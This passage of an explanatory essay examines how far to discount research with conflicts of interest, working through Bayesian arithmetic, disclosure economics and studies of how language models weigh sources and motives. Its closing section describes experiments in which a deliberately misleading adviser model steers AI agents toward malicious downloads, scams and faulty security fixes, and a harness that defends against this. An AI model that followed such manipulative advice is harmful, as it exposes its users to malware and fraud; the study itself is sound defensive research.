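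Bero wanted funding to be a standard item in risk-of-bias assessments because sponsored studies reach more favourable results even when they score as well as others on method. The existing items don't capture whatever produces this difference. A reviewer who ignores the sponsor therefore treats a sponsored study and an independent one with the same method scores as equally reliable, although the evidence suggests that, on average, they aren't.

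Sterne argued that reviewers should look directly for the specific faults that make results wrong, such as missing data or unreported outcomes, rather than treat funding as a fault in itself. Lima and colleagues agree. An automatic penalty for industry funding could also count the same fault twice, by marking a study down once for missing data and again for its funding.

Sterne's approach is better when the faults are visible. It fails in cases like the Japanese Spousal Smoking Study, where the fault lay in data that readers never saw and the sponsor was the only warning. A later tool for clinical trials, TACIT (Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials), takes a middle course. Reviewers decide whether the interests behind a trial are a serious concern and factor that into their judgment of the trial, without applying a fixed penalty.

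In Scientific American's *The Ties That Bind*, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman calls the focus on financial conflicts a distraction from, or even an obstacle to, a journal's main task of judging research on its scientific merit. Krimsky replies that editors, reviewers and readers should know about financial interests, and that it is naive to think science operates outside its social context.

Rothman is right that a claim's truth doesn't depend on who paid for the work. But most readers can't judge a study on its merits alone, because they don't have its data, its drafts or the sponsor's unpublished studies. They have to rely partly on the authors' word, and the authors' interests are relevant to how much they should trust it. Rothman's position is stronger when readers can inspect more of the underlying work. A trial with a published protocol and open data warrants less suspicion than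 an unsigned policy report, even if the same company paid for both.

A system that discounts only for money also risks treating sources unequally, because it will be too trusting of committed campaigners and of academics defending their life's work. Convictions are harder to identify than funders, but Smith suspects that some non-financial conflicts have stronger effects than money. While Smith was editor, the BMJ tried requiring authors to declare every kind of conflict, found the rule unworkable, and went back to requiring financial declarations and encouraging the rest.

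### How far human readers discount

Doctors discount industry trials heavily. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues surveyed 500 board-certified specialists in internal medicine. According to Barrios and colleagues' summary, the doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug tested in an industry-funded trial as one tested in a trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The risk ratio of 1.27 can't show whether this discount is too severe, because it measures how much more often sponsored trials are favourable, not how far each one overstates a drug's benefits.

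Barrios and colleagues ran the broadest survey of this kind. They showed academic economists and a representative sample of Americans short descriptions of research findings, varied the authors' interests at random and asked how far people trusted the conclusions. On average a conflict of interest reduced trust in an economics paper by 30%, and by 25% among the most eminent economists. The kind of conflict made a large difference:

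| What respondents learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author took $10,000 in consulting fees | −37% |
| The author took $1 million | −44% |
| The author was looking for a job with a body that benefits from the findings | −42% |
| The author had been an expert witness for a private plaintiff | −28% |
| The author had been an expert witness for the US Department of Justice | −15% |
| The findings match the author's political ideology | about −17% |
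| A company supplied the data and could review the results | −52% |
| A company supplied the data and gave up that right | +12% |

Increasing the fee a hundredfold reduced trust in the author by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues infer that bias comes mainly from motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely find the convenient answer more convincing, and less from authors selling results. But the survey measured what people believe about bias, so it can't show how bias arises. Respondents cared more about who controlled the data than about the size of the payment, which fits the tobacco cases.

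Respondents also discounted papers with conflicts of interest less when the papers were in their own field. Specialists in industrial organisation, who study competition between firms, discounted an expert witness's antitrust paper less than financial economists did. Financial economists, in turn, were more lenient towards a paid consultant's paper on a trading strategy. Experts may underestimate how much funding influences research in their field, even if they are the best judges of its methods.

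The 30% figure understates how much less people value a conflicted paper than one without conflicts, because it measures the drop from a level of trust that is already partly discounted. Readers who know nothing about a paper's funding allow for the chance of a conflict, and Barrios and colleagues found one in 59% of the papers that the *American Economic Review* published in 2022 and 2023. If a paper without conflicts is worth 1 and a conflicted one is worth *d*, an unlabelled paper is worth 0.41 + 0.59*d*. If a conflicted paper is worth 30% less than that, *d* is about 0.49. This simplified calculation agrees with the researchers' own estimate that conflicted papers are worth less than half as much as others. They put the value at 38% for papers by highly paid expert witnesses and at 25% where a company supplied private data and could review the results.

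Barrios and colleagues tested whether such discounts are reasonable by comparing them with the biases that other researchers measured, including the one in central bank papers. The discounts were similar to the measured biases. They also gave the same descriptions to GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI language model, and its answers were closer to the economists' than to the public's.

People discount research with conflicts of interest less in practice than in surveys. Christian Leuz and colleagues studied which medical papers were included in a database of important new research for family doctors, and found that disclosing an author's conflict lowered a paper's chance of inclusion by between 7% and 16.5%. Barrios and colleagues think this understates the true discount, because people hesitate to punish a powerful colleague. People may also claim to distrust conflicted research more than they actually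 do when choosing what to read.

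## How far to discount a source: the arithmetic

Surveys show how far people discount research with a conflict of interest. Bayes' rule shows how far they should, given some estimate of how such sources behave. The rule is simplest with odds. If a product is as likely to be safe as harmful, the odds on safety are 1 to 1. A reader who meets new evidence multiplies the odds by the Bayes factor, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the product is safe than if it is harmful:

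odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

Multiplying even odds by a factor of 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Discounting a source means using a factor closer to 1 for its claims.

### One review

A captured source is one whose published conclusions depend on its funder's interest as well as on the evidence. Suppose an independent review calls a safe product safe with probability 0.8 and a harmful one safe with probability 0.2. For a review captured by the manufacturer, the probabilities are 0.98 for a safe product and 0.9 for a harmful one. These numbers are invented for illustration.

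The independent review has a Bayes factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and the captured one 0.98 ÷ 0.9 = 1.09. Often the reader doesn't know which kind of review it is. If there is a 30% chance of capture, the reader has to work out how probable the verdict "safe" is in each case:

- if the product is safe: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.854
- if the product is harmful: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

The factor for the review of unknown status is 0.854 ÷ 0.41, or about 2.1. A reader who starts at even odds should end up 80% sure of safety after the independent review, 52% after the captured one and 68% after the one of unknown status.

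Captured reviews are a minority, but they supply 0.27 of the 0.41, about two-thirds of all the "safe" verdicts on harmful products. Averaging the two factors, which gives 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1.09 = 3.1, therefore understates how much a modest chance of capture weakens a "safe" verdict.

Even the captured review has a factor slightly above 1, so its verdict is weak evidence of safety rather than evidence of harm. A factor below 1 requires a further assumption, such as that makers of harmful products pay for reviews more often. If 40% of reviews of harmful products are captured but only 20% of reviews of safe ones are, discovering the capture halves the odds of safety and the verdict barely raises them, for a combined factor of 0.54 (0.5 × 1.09). But companies with good products also have reasons to pay for praise, so the assumption needs evidence in each industry.

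### Where the numbers could come from

In Barnes and Bero's study of review articles on passive smoking, the probability of calling a harmful product safe was about 0.94 for authors with tobacco ties and 0.13 for the rest. The study can't show how often either group would have called a harmless product safe.

Capture appears to be much milder in drug trials. In the example based on Cochrane's figures, 50 of 100 independent studies favoured the product, compared with 64 of 100 sponsored ones. Suppose half of the drugs work and independent trials have the same probabilities as the independent review above, which would produce those 50. To produce 64, the two probabilities for sponsored trials have to add up to 1.28. They might range from 0.8 and 0.48 to 1 and 0.28, which puts the Bayes factor between 1.7 and 3.6. That is well above 1.09, even on the assumption that bias explains the whole gap.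 A reader who applied the tobacco discount to every sponsored drug trial would throw away a lot of good evidence.

Improving the independent reviews has a limited effect. With a 30% chance of capture, at least 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of harmful products get a "safe" verdict, so the factor for a review of unknown status can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.27, or about 3.7, however careful the independent reviewers are. The only ways to exceed that limit are to find out who paid for the review or to check the work itself.

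### Five reviews that agree

Now suppose the reader finds five reviews that all say "safe". If each has an independent 30% chance of capture, the reader multiplies the five factors of 2.083 to get about 39. The probability of safety rises from 50% to 97.5%.

But the five may share a funder. If they are either all independent or all captured, and the reader doesn't know which, the sum has to treat them as a group:

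- if the product is safe: 0.7 × 0.8⁵ + 0.3 × 0.98⁵ = 0.229 + 0.271 = 0.501
- if the product is harmful: 0.7 × 0.2⁵ + 0.3 × 0.9⁵ = 0.0002 + 0.1771 = 0.1774

The joint factor is 0.501 ÷ 0.1774, or about 2.8, which raises the probability of safety to only 74%. Five reviews of this kind therefore provide little more evidence than one.

Agreement among the five reviews also makes it more likely that the funder has captured them. Even if the product is safe, five independent reviews will all be favorable only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), while five captured ones nearly always will be. If the product is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, five "safe" verdicts raise the probability of capture from 0.30 to (0.271 + 0.177) ÷ (0.501 + 0.177) = 0.66.

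The table repeats the calculation for other starting chances of capture.

| Chance of capture | Factor for one review | Five reviews, unrelated status | Five reviews, shared status | Chance of capture after five agree (shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0% |
| 1% | 3.9 | 872 | 54 | 4% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 255 | 6.5 | 34% |
| 30% | 2.1 | 39 | 2.8 | 66% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 11 | 2.1 | 82% |
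| 100% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 100% |

A 1% chance of capture hardly matters for a single review, but if five reviews share that chance, it cuts their joint factor from 1,024 to 54. Five independent reviews would almost never all be wrong, so if all five are wrong, the most likely explanation is a common sponsor, even if one was improbable to begin with.

At a 30% chance that the group is captured, a sixth "safe" verdict from it leaves the factor at 2.8. Replacing one of the five verdicts with "harmful" raises the factor slightly, to 3.1, because a captured group would seldom allow a dissenting verdict. Identifying the funder would change the factor far more, to 1,024 if the group turns out to be independent or 1.5 if it is captured. A search system with time for one more query would do better to look for the funder than for another review.

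Most real cases fall between the two extremes. If three of the five reviews share one possible sponsor and two share another, the group factors are 2.86 and 2.72, for a joint factor of 7.8. The answer also depends on how often captured reviewers clear harmful products. If they do so 60% of the time instead of 90%, the factor for one review rises only from 2.1 to 2.7, but the factor for five reviews with shared status rises from 2.8 to 21. Anyone who reports a joint factor should therefore give a range.

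All these calculations assume that reviewers with the same status reach their verdicts separately. Even reviewers with no sponsor often read the same studies and can make the same mistake, so 1,024 is too high for them.

### A conclusion against the funder's interest

The discount applies only when the captured review calls a product safe. That review calls a safe product harmful with probability 0.02 and a harmful one harmful with probability 0.1, so its verdict of harm has a factor of 0.1 ÷ 0.02 = 5 in favour of harm. The same verdict from an independent review has a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The captured review's verdict carries slightly more weight here because it so rarely calls a safe product harmful.

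A reader who doesn't know whether a source is captured can also take a report of harm almost at face value. With a 30% chance of capture, the factor for a report of harm is 0.59 ÷ 0.146, or 4.0, compared with 2.1 for a report of safety from the same source. A system that gave each website a single credibility score, whatever the site concluded, would miss this difference.

The result depends on false admissions being very rare. If captured reviews called 5% of safe products harmful instead of 2%, the factor would fall from 5 to 2. The reader also has to know what the funder wants. A tobacco company that sells e-cigarettes may profit from a finding that cigarettes are worse, and the sweetener industry's competitors paid for reviews that found against sweeteners. A sponsor might also allow a small concession to make its other claims more believable. Hanover's report that doubted Netanyahu's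 theory about university funding deserves weight on that theory, but it is no reason to trust the other 123 reports.

### Work that readers can check

Trust matters less when readers can inspect the data and methods. Suppose a check clears every correct "safe" verdict and catches three-quarters of the wrong ones. A captured review of a harmful product would then call it safe and pass the check with probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. A captured review that passed would have a factor of 0.98 ÷ 0.225 = 4.4, slightly better than an unchecked independent review. If the check caught 90% of wrong verdicts, the factor would be about 11.

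In general, a check that catches a share *k* of the wrong verdicts multiplies the factor by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*). As *k* approaches 1, the funder's identity stops mattering. But *k* measures only the faults a reader can find in what the authors released. Publishing the analysis code does not reveal data the authors left out, as in the Japanese Spousal Smoking Study, or trials the company never published.

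### Honest studies, misleading selection

A sponsor can control which studies readers see without altering any of them. In the simulation described earlier, the propagandist passed on other scientists' results. Weatherall and colleagues also modelled what they call biased production, in which the propagandist runs studies by the same sound methods as everyone else but publishes only those that happen to favour the worse treatment.

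The propagandist does best with the smallest possible studies. Suppose the propagandist can fund tests on 1,000 patients, and a new treatment works 55% of the time. One study of all 1,000 would very probably show that the treatment is better than the old one, leaving the propagandist with nothing to publish. A thousand studies of one patient each would yield about 450 failures, and publishing only those would make it look as if the treatment had never worked.

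The simulated policy makers are deciding whether the treatment works 55% of the time or 45%. Each failure is 0.55 ÷ 0.45 = 1.22 times as probable if the rate is 45%, so ten failures multiply the odds in favour of that wrong answer by 7.4. Someone who knew that the propagandist forwards only failures should use a factor of about 1 instead of 7.4, because a propagandist with enough patients could find ten failures at either rate. The failures become informative only when the reader knows the total number of patients, which is one reason to want a public register of trials.

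Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war between scientists and a propagandist over a policy maker's belief. In each round, the scientists' results multiply the policy maker's belief in the truth by a number above 1 on average, and the propagandist's selection of results multiplies it by a number below 1. If the product of the two is below 1, a longer scientific debate makes the policy maker more wrong. Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help. When the propagandist shares other people's results and policy makers listen to a fixed number of scientists, extra scientists mostly produce more chance findings for the propagandist to use. Fewer, larger studies give the propagandist fewer such findings to share.

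Selection can also act on scientists. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts with drugs that doctors prescribed in the 1980s to suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent heart attacks. Cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were enthusiastic about the drugs, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

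Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views did not change after he began working with industry, but the money let researchers like him publish more, write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. Their measure became the default, even for researchers without industry funding. Then, in 1989, a large trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, they killed tens of thousands of people or more.

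Holman and Bruner simulated this process with 20 researchers who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose judgment money cannot influence. The drug succeeds 45% of the time and no treatment succeeds 50% of the time, but each researcher's method slightly overstates or understates both rates. Industry pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favor the drug by more than a set threshold. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of a colleague, most probably a productive one. Differences in method made the group less reliable even without industry money. Industry money reduced its reliability further, and larger amounts had a larger effect.

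An independent funder could add to the harm by rewarding the most productive researchers, since industry had often made them productive. The group did much better when the funder ignored industry-funded work when awarding grants.

Both models are simplified. They show that honest researchers can mislead readers in this way, but not how often it happens. They also show a limit of discounting each paper separately. An unfunded study that used the quick measure would have kept its full weight, even though industry had helped make that measure standard. Studies with different funders may not be independent evidence if they share a method that one funder promoted.

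### What silence means

Readers often have no funding statement. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives an argument for assuming the worst. In his model, a salesman can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them, and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. Milgrom proved that the buyer will then treat anything withheld as unfavourable, and that the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant.

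The reasoning is easiest to see with five institutes that get 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their money from industry. If none discloses its funding, readers assume each gets the average, 50%. The institutes at 0% and 25% look better if they disclose, so they do. The average among the silent rises to 75%, so the institute at 50% discloses too. The average then rises to 87.5%, and the institute at 75% discloses. At the end of this process, which economists call unravelling, only the institute that depends entirely on industry has nothing to gain by disclosing.

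*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the assumptions behind it, including that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. If disclosure has a cost, only sellers above some level of quality will disclose. Suppose disclosure is worthwhile for an institute only if it lowers readers' estimate of its industry funding by more than 30 percentage points. The institutes at 0% and 25% still disclose, but the one at 50% would lower the estimate by only 25 points, so it stays silent. A reader who assumed that all three silent institutes were wholly industry-funded would be wrong about two of them.

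Readers may also not be suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so withholding bad news benefited the players who did it.

Hidden funding also violates Milgrom's assumption that the buyer can detect withholding. An outsider can't tell a front group with a secret sponsor from a small institute that never thought to publish its accounts. Milgrom mentions the case in which the buyer can't verify how much the salesman knows, but doesn't explore it.

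A reader can use Bayes' rule to weigh a missing funding statement by estimating how often independent and captured authors leave one out. In a journal that requires disclosure, perhaps 5% of independent authors and 50% of captured ones do so. An omission is then ten times as likely from a captured author. If the starting chance of capture is again 30%, the omission raises it to 81%. Where disclosure is unusual, the figures might be 90% and 95%, and the chance rises only to 31%. The 1967 Harvard review, which didn't disclose its sugar-industry funding, is an example of the second case because its journal did not yet require disclosure.

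Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A language model that reads short extracts is closer to this buyer's position, and a missing funding statement may mean only that the extract ended before it.

### The penalty on honest disclosure

The simplest rule for a search system is to mark down any source that declares industry money and trust the rest. Suppose that 70 of 100 reviews have no industry funding and are independent. Companies paid for the other 30, and 15 of those disclose the funding while 15 hide it. Assume that half of the reviews that disclose it are captured, and all of those that hide it are.

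| Review | Factor under the simple rule | Factor under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Declares company funding | 1.09 | 1.62 |
| Declares nothing | 4 | 2.57 |

The simple rule discounts disclosed reviews too much, since half of them are sound, and discounts those with no disclosure too little, since 15 of the 85 are captured. A company would raise the weight of its review from 1.09 to 4 by hiding its role.

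Using the correct factors reduces this reward but doesn't remove it, because readers still group a hidden sponsor's review with 70 independent ones. Removing the reward requires detecting hidden sponsors. From even odds, a disclosed review leaves the reader 62% sure of safety. A hidden one leaves the reader 72% sure if nobody uncovers sponsors, and 52% sure once its sponsor is uncovered. If readers uncover half of the hidden sponsors, the average for hidden reviews is 64%. If they uncover about 60%, the average drops to 62%, the same as for disclosed reviews. The threshold depends on the invented numbers, but the example shows that a system doesn't need to catch every hidden funder to make disclosure the better choice.

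Dranove and Jin cite an argument by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore that people discount biased advice too little after an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, and that advisers may feel free to exaggerate more once they have disclosed it.

### Deriving the discount from motives

The calculations so far took the captured reviewer's probabilities as given. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, derive such probabilities from what a speaker stands to gain. Their subject is motivational vigilance, which means adjusting trust in a statement for the speaker's intentions and incentives. The model has three main equations. The first describes what the speaker wants:

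J(a) = λRₗ(a) + (1 − λ)Rₛ(a)

Here *a* is an action the listener might take, such as using a product. Rₗ(a) is the listener's reward from that action, and Rₛ(a) is the speaker's. The speaker's benevolence, λ (lambda), ranges from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). J(a) is the joint reward, a blend of the two rewards.

The second equation gives the probability that the speaker chooses a particular statement, *u*:

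Pₛ(u | Rₛ, Rₗ, λ, A) ∝ exp{βₛ × Σ J(a) π(a | u)}

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". *A* is the set of available actions, and Σ sums over all of them. π(a | u) is the probability that a naive listener, who takes statements literally, chooses action *a* after hearing *u*. The exponential function, exp, turns a higher expected reward into a higher probability, and βₛ (beta) sets how reliably the speaker picks the most rewarding statement.

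The third equation describes the vigilant listener, who reasons backwards from the statement to the likely reward:

Pₗ(Rₗ | u) ∝ Pₛ(u | Rₛ, Rₗ, λ, A) × P(Rₛ) × P(Rₗ) × P(λ)

P(Rₛ), P(Rₗ) and P(λ) are the listener's prior beliefs about the speaker's reward, the listener's own reward and the speaker's benevolence. The listener applies Bayes' rule again, with the speaker's motives among the unknowns, and adds up the result over every possible value of Rₛ and λ.

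A small example shows how it produces a discount. A speaker either recommends a product or warns against it, and a naive listener always obeys. The listener's reward is 1 for using a safe product or avoiding a harmful one, and 0 otherwise. The speaker's reward is 1 if the listener uses the product, and 0 otherwise. βₛ is 4, and λ is 0.225, which makes the speaker mostly selfish. If the product is safe, recommending it has a joint reward of 1 and warning against it has 0, so the speaker recommends it with probability 0.98. If the product is harmful, the joint rewards are 0.775 and 0.225, so the speaker still recommends it with probability 0.90. These are the captured reviewer's probabilities, and their ratio is 1.09, so a recommendation is only slightly more likely for a safe product than for a harmful one.

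The factor would be about 2.5 if the same speaker had no stake in the product, and about 55 if the speaker had the stake but was purely altruistic. The discount therefore depends on payment and character together. In simulations by Oktar and colleagues, the listener learned nothing from a purely selfish speaker's claim (λ = 0).

People reason in roughly this way. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports two online experiments on advice about credit cards, houses and medicines. In the first, 626 participants trusted a recommendation less as the adviser's bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the adviser was benevolent. A crude formula, benevolence minus incentive, predicted their answers about as well as the full model. In the second, with 555 participants, the adviser's reward rose and fell with the listener's, for example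 because they split the bonus. Larger incentives then increased trust, which only the full model predicted.

A funder's stake is therefore not always a reason to discount a source. A sponsor that loses money when the research is wrong has an incentive to get it right, and the size of the payment matters less than whether the sponsor gains from error. The experimenters also told participants what the adviser would earn, which readers of astroturfed expertise don't know. When the sponsor is hidden, the listener has only the prior P(Rₛ), which corresponds to the 30% chance of capture in the earlier example. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has since used these equations as a benchmark for language models.

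## What models now do with a source's identity and motives

Researchers can test whether a language model takes account of a source by attributing the same claim to different sources. In such experiments, models have responded consistently to some features of a source, such as an official-sounding name, but hardly at all to others, including its record for accuracy.

### Reliable and unreliable news sites

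*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest of these experiments, with 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. Then they told it what a named news site had supposedly answered, and asked again. The site's supposed answer was either correct or a third, a half, twice or three times the correct figure. The 132 sites ranged from obscure to popular and from unreliable to reliable, according to a composite of several organisations' ratings.

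Source discernment means changing one's belief more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured it as the rank correlation between a site's reliability and how much the model changed its answer. A score of 1 would mean that more reliable sites always produced larger changes, and 0 that reliability made no difference. The 13 models scored between 0.019 and 0.06. In pairs of trials with the same question and the same distortion, the more reliable site produced the larger change 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ties counted as half, and the models kept their first answer in about 48% of all trials, so this percentage had less room to rise than a range of 0 to 100% suggests.

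Popularity mattered about twice as much as reliability, but neither had much influence (correlations of 0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a proxy for trustworthiness. That would help sponsors, because they can buy publicity more easily than they can build a long record of accuracy.

The models weren't much better at judging the claims themselves. In 21% of all trials, a model with a wrong first answer moved towards the truth, and in 22% it moved away. In another 8%, a model abandoned a correct answer.

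Ashkinaze and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that they had searched the web and found the claim there, because a model might reasonably ignore a source when it has only the user's word for what the source said. Source discernment stayed near zero. Nobody should expect a score close to 1, since a site's overall rating may be a poor guide to the accuracy of its figure for pupils per teacher in Angola. But more than 90% of the American chatbot users in an accompanying survey agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source.

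### Rating a source and using the rating

Perhaps the models couldn't tell reliable sites from unreliable ones. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested this by asking eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news outlets. On average, the ratings correlated at 0.59 with those of human experts and at 0.81 with one another. The models seem to share some of their errors, so a second model's agreement is weak confirmation of the first one's rating. The models also showed a liberal bias when rating US outlets. Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information, while smaller ones were more likely to make up a rating. Models would also lack information about a newly created institute.

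*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings of news sites with those of two rating services, NewsGuard and Media Bias Fact Check, and found that the models associated credibility with particular linguistic features. Ratings that depend on wording offer little protection against sponsors, who control the wording of their own pages.

Models can thus rate well-known outlets moderately well, and Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether they use those ratings. One prompt told the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1, then to change its answer significantly for a highly reliable site and minimally for a less reliable one. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the composite scores. Changes in the answers correlated at 0.46 with the model's own ratings, but at only 0.089 with the composite scores. The models misjudged many sites, and their answers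 only loosely followed their own ratings. The 0.46 may also overstate how much the ratings influenced the answers, because the model had already seen the claim when it rated the site and could have rated a site lower for an implausible number.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four prompts in all.

| Prompt | What it told the model to do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Rate the site, then change the answer accordingly | Better source discernment |
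| Bayesian | Treat the site's answer as evidence whose strength depends on the site's reliability | Better source discernment, but too many large changes, including from correct answers |
| Defence | Decide whether the first answer was correct before changing it | More correct answers kept |
| Step by step | Reason before answering | Better results on two measures of truth |

They recommend adding such instructions to search systems because they require few resources. The benefit for source discernment is also small, since 0.089 is still close to zero.

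### Official-sounding names and repetition

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used fictional subjects and invented sources so that neither the models' prior knowledge nor the outlets' reputations could affect the results. They showed 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) two descriptions of a person, building or event that differed in one detail, and asked which version of the detail was right. They then attributed each description to a source and measured how the probability of each answer changed. They presented each of the 7,440 pairs of descriptions in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

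All 13 models favoured a description with a source over one without. Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Across the models, government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

These preferences are far more consistent than anything in the news-site experiment, probably because the models had no prior answer and could recognise the type of source from its name. The agencies and newspapers were invented, so the models had no track record to rely on, yet a source that merely sounded like a civil registry outranked a named person. Schuster and colleagues did not test policy institutes, but a front group that calls itself one may well benefit from its name in the same way.

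Models often switched from a more credible source's information to a less credible source's when the latter appeared more than once. Schuster and colleagues developed extra training that reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Repetition is an especially serious problem in sponsored research, where several agreeing papers may share a funder and can then provide little more evidence than one.

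Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. They made 15 kinds of comparison with each of the 13 models, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model's stated preference was significantly stronger than the one it had shown in its answers, and in the same direction. In 38 cases, it was the reverse. Developers who want to know how a model treats sources therefore need to observe its answers as well as ask it.

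Models can also respond to an author's identity when they shouldn't. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics and rate their agreement with each one. They repeated the ratings under ten descriptions of the author, for 192,000 ratings in total. With no author named, average agreement was above 90%. When the author was "a person from China", all four models agreed less. The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwanese sovereignty was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese author should support the official position.

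*Justice in Judgment* (2025) similarly found that models reviewing scientific papers disadvantaged authors from lower-ranked institutions. Instructing models to pay more attention to who wrote something could therefore strengthen prejudice as well as justified skepticism.

### Motives in simple and realistic settings

A source with a good record may still have a reason to mislead on a particular question. Wu and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether models take such motives into account.

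In a guessing game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a noisy image. They could revise their estimate after seeing another player's number, which was either given as advice or "spied" without that player intending to share it. Both models moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do. The models also moved further when the players shared the reward than when they competed. Reasoning step by step made the models easier to sway, and in three of four cases they then moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, compared with about 35% for people.

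The second experiment used the vigilance equations as its benchmark. Sixteen advisers recommended options in finance, property and medicine. They differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they earned from a recommendation. The models rated each option, and separately rated the advisers' trustworthiness and incentives. Wu and colleagues put the adviser ratings into the equations and compared the predictions with the models' ratings of the options.

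| Model | Correlation with the equations | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Three smaller models | 0.288 to 0.608 | 0.266 to 0.701 |

The larger conventional models matched the equations closely and people even more closely. The reasoning models o3-mini, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.793 when it received the recommendation itself but −0.141 when it was helping a user who had received one, which is the position of a chatbot that searches the web for someone.

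For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues removed the brand names from transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B how good the product was, how much the channel gained from the deal and how trustworthy the channel was. The correlation between the models' answers and the equations fell to between −0.011 and 0.190.

A low correlation means that the models' judgments of a product had little to do with their judgments of the channel's trustworthiness and incentives, not that the models accepted the advertisements' claims. Wu and colleagues point out that the models may have used information about the speaker's competence, which the equations leave out. But the equations generally fitted the shortest quarter of the transcripts better than the longest, which suggests that other details distracted the models from the motive.

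One sentence added to the prompt told the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, especially its intentions and incentives. This raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight of them, but never above 0.312. The reminder was also easy to apply because a sponsored segment is recognisably an advertisement, whereas a model reading a front group's report can't consider an incentive that nothing in the text reveals.

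### Bad advice to AI agents

Newer models have similar trouble when they act as agents, carrying out tasks for a user. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that included malicious ones, picking the best offer from listings that included a scam, and choosing the code change that repaired a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an outside adviser that had the right solution and was instructed either to help or to mislead.

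Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Good advice raised this to 91%, and bad advice cut it to about 31%. How well an agent did without advice did not predict how well it resisted bad advice. Bad advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 75 percentage points on the website tasks but only 10 on the coding tasks.

The agents could tell good advice from bad when asked. When Robinson and colleagues had them estimate the value of the recommended action on a scale from −1 to 1, the average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The models often acted against these judgments, as they did with the news sites.

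Warning the agents that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 percentage points of the loss, and a "vigilance harness" recovered 36. The harness prompts the model, in separate contexts, to identify the action the adviser recommends, estimate that action's value (*v*), and choose what it would do without advice. The model doesn't see the persuasive text when it estimates the value or makes its own choice. The harness then uses *v* to update λ, its estimate of the adviser's usefulness. If the adviser and the model disagree, the harness follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

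Under the researchers' settings, λ starts at 0.5, and after one piece of advice with a positive *v* it becomes:

λ = 0.5 + *v*² ÷ 4

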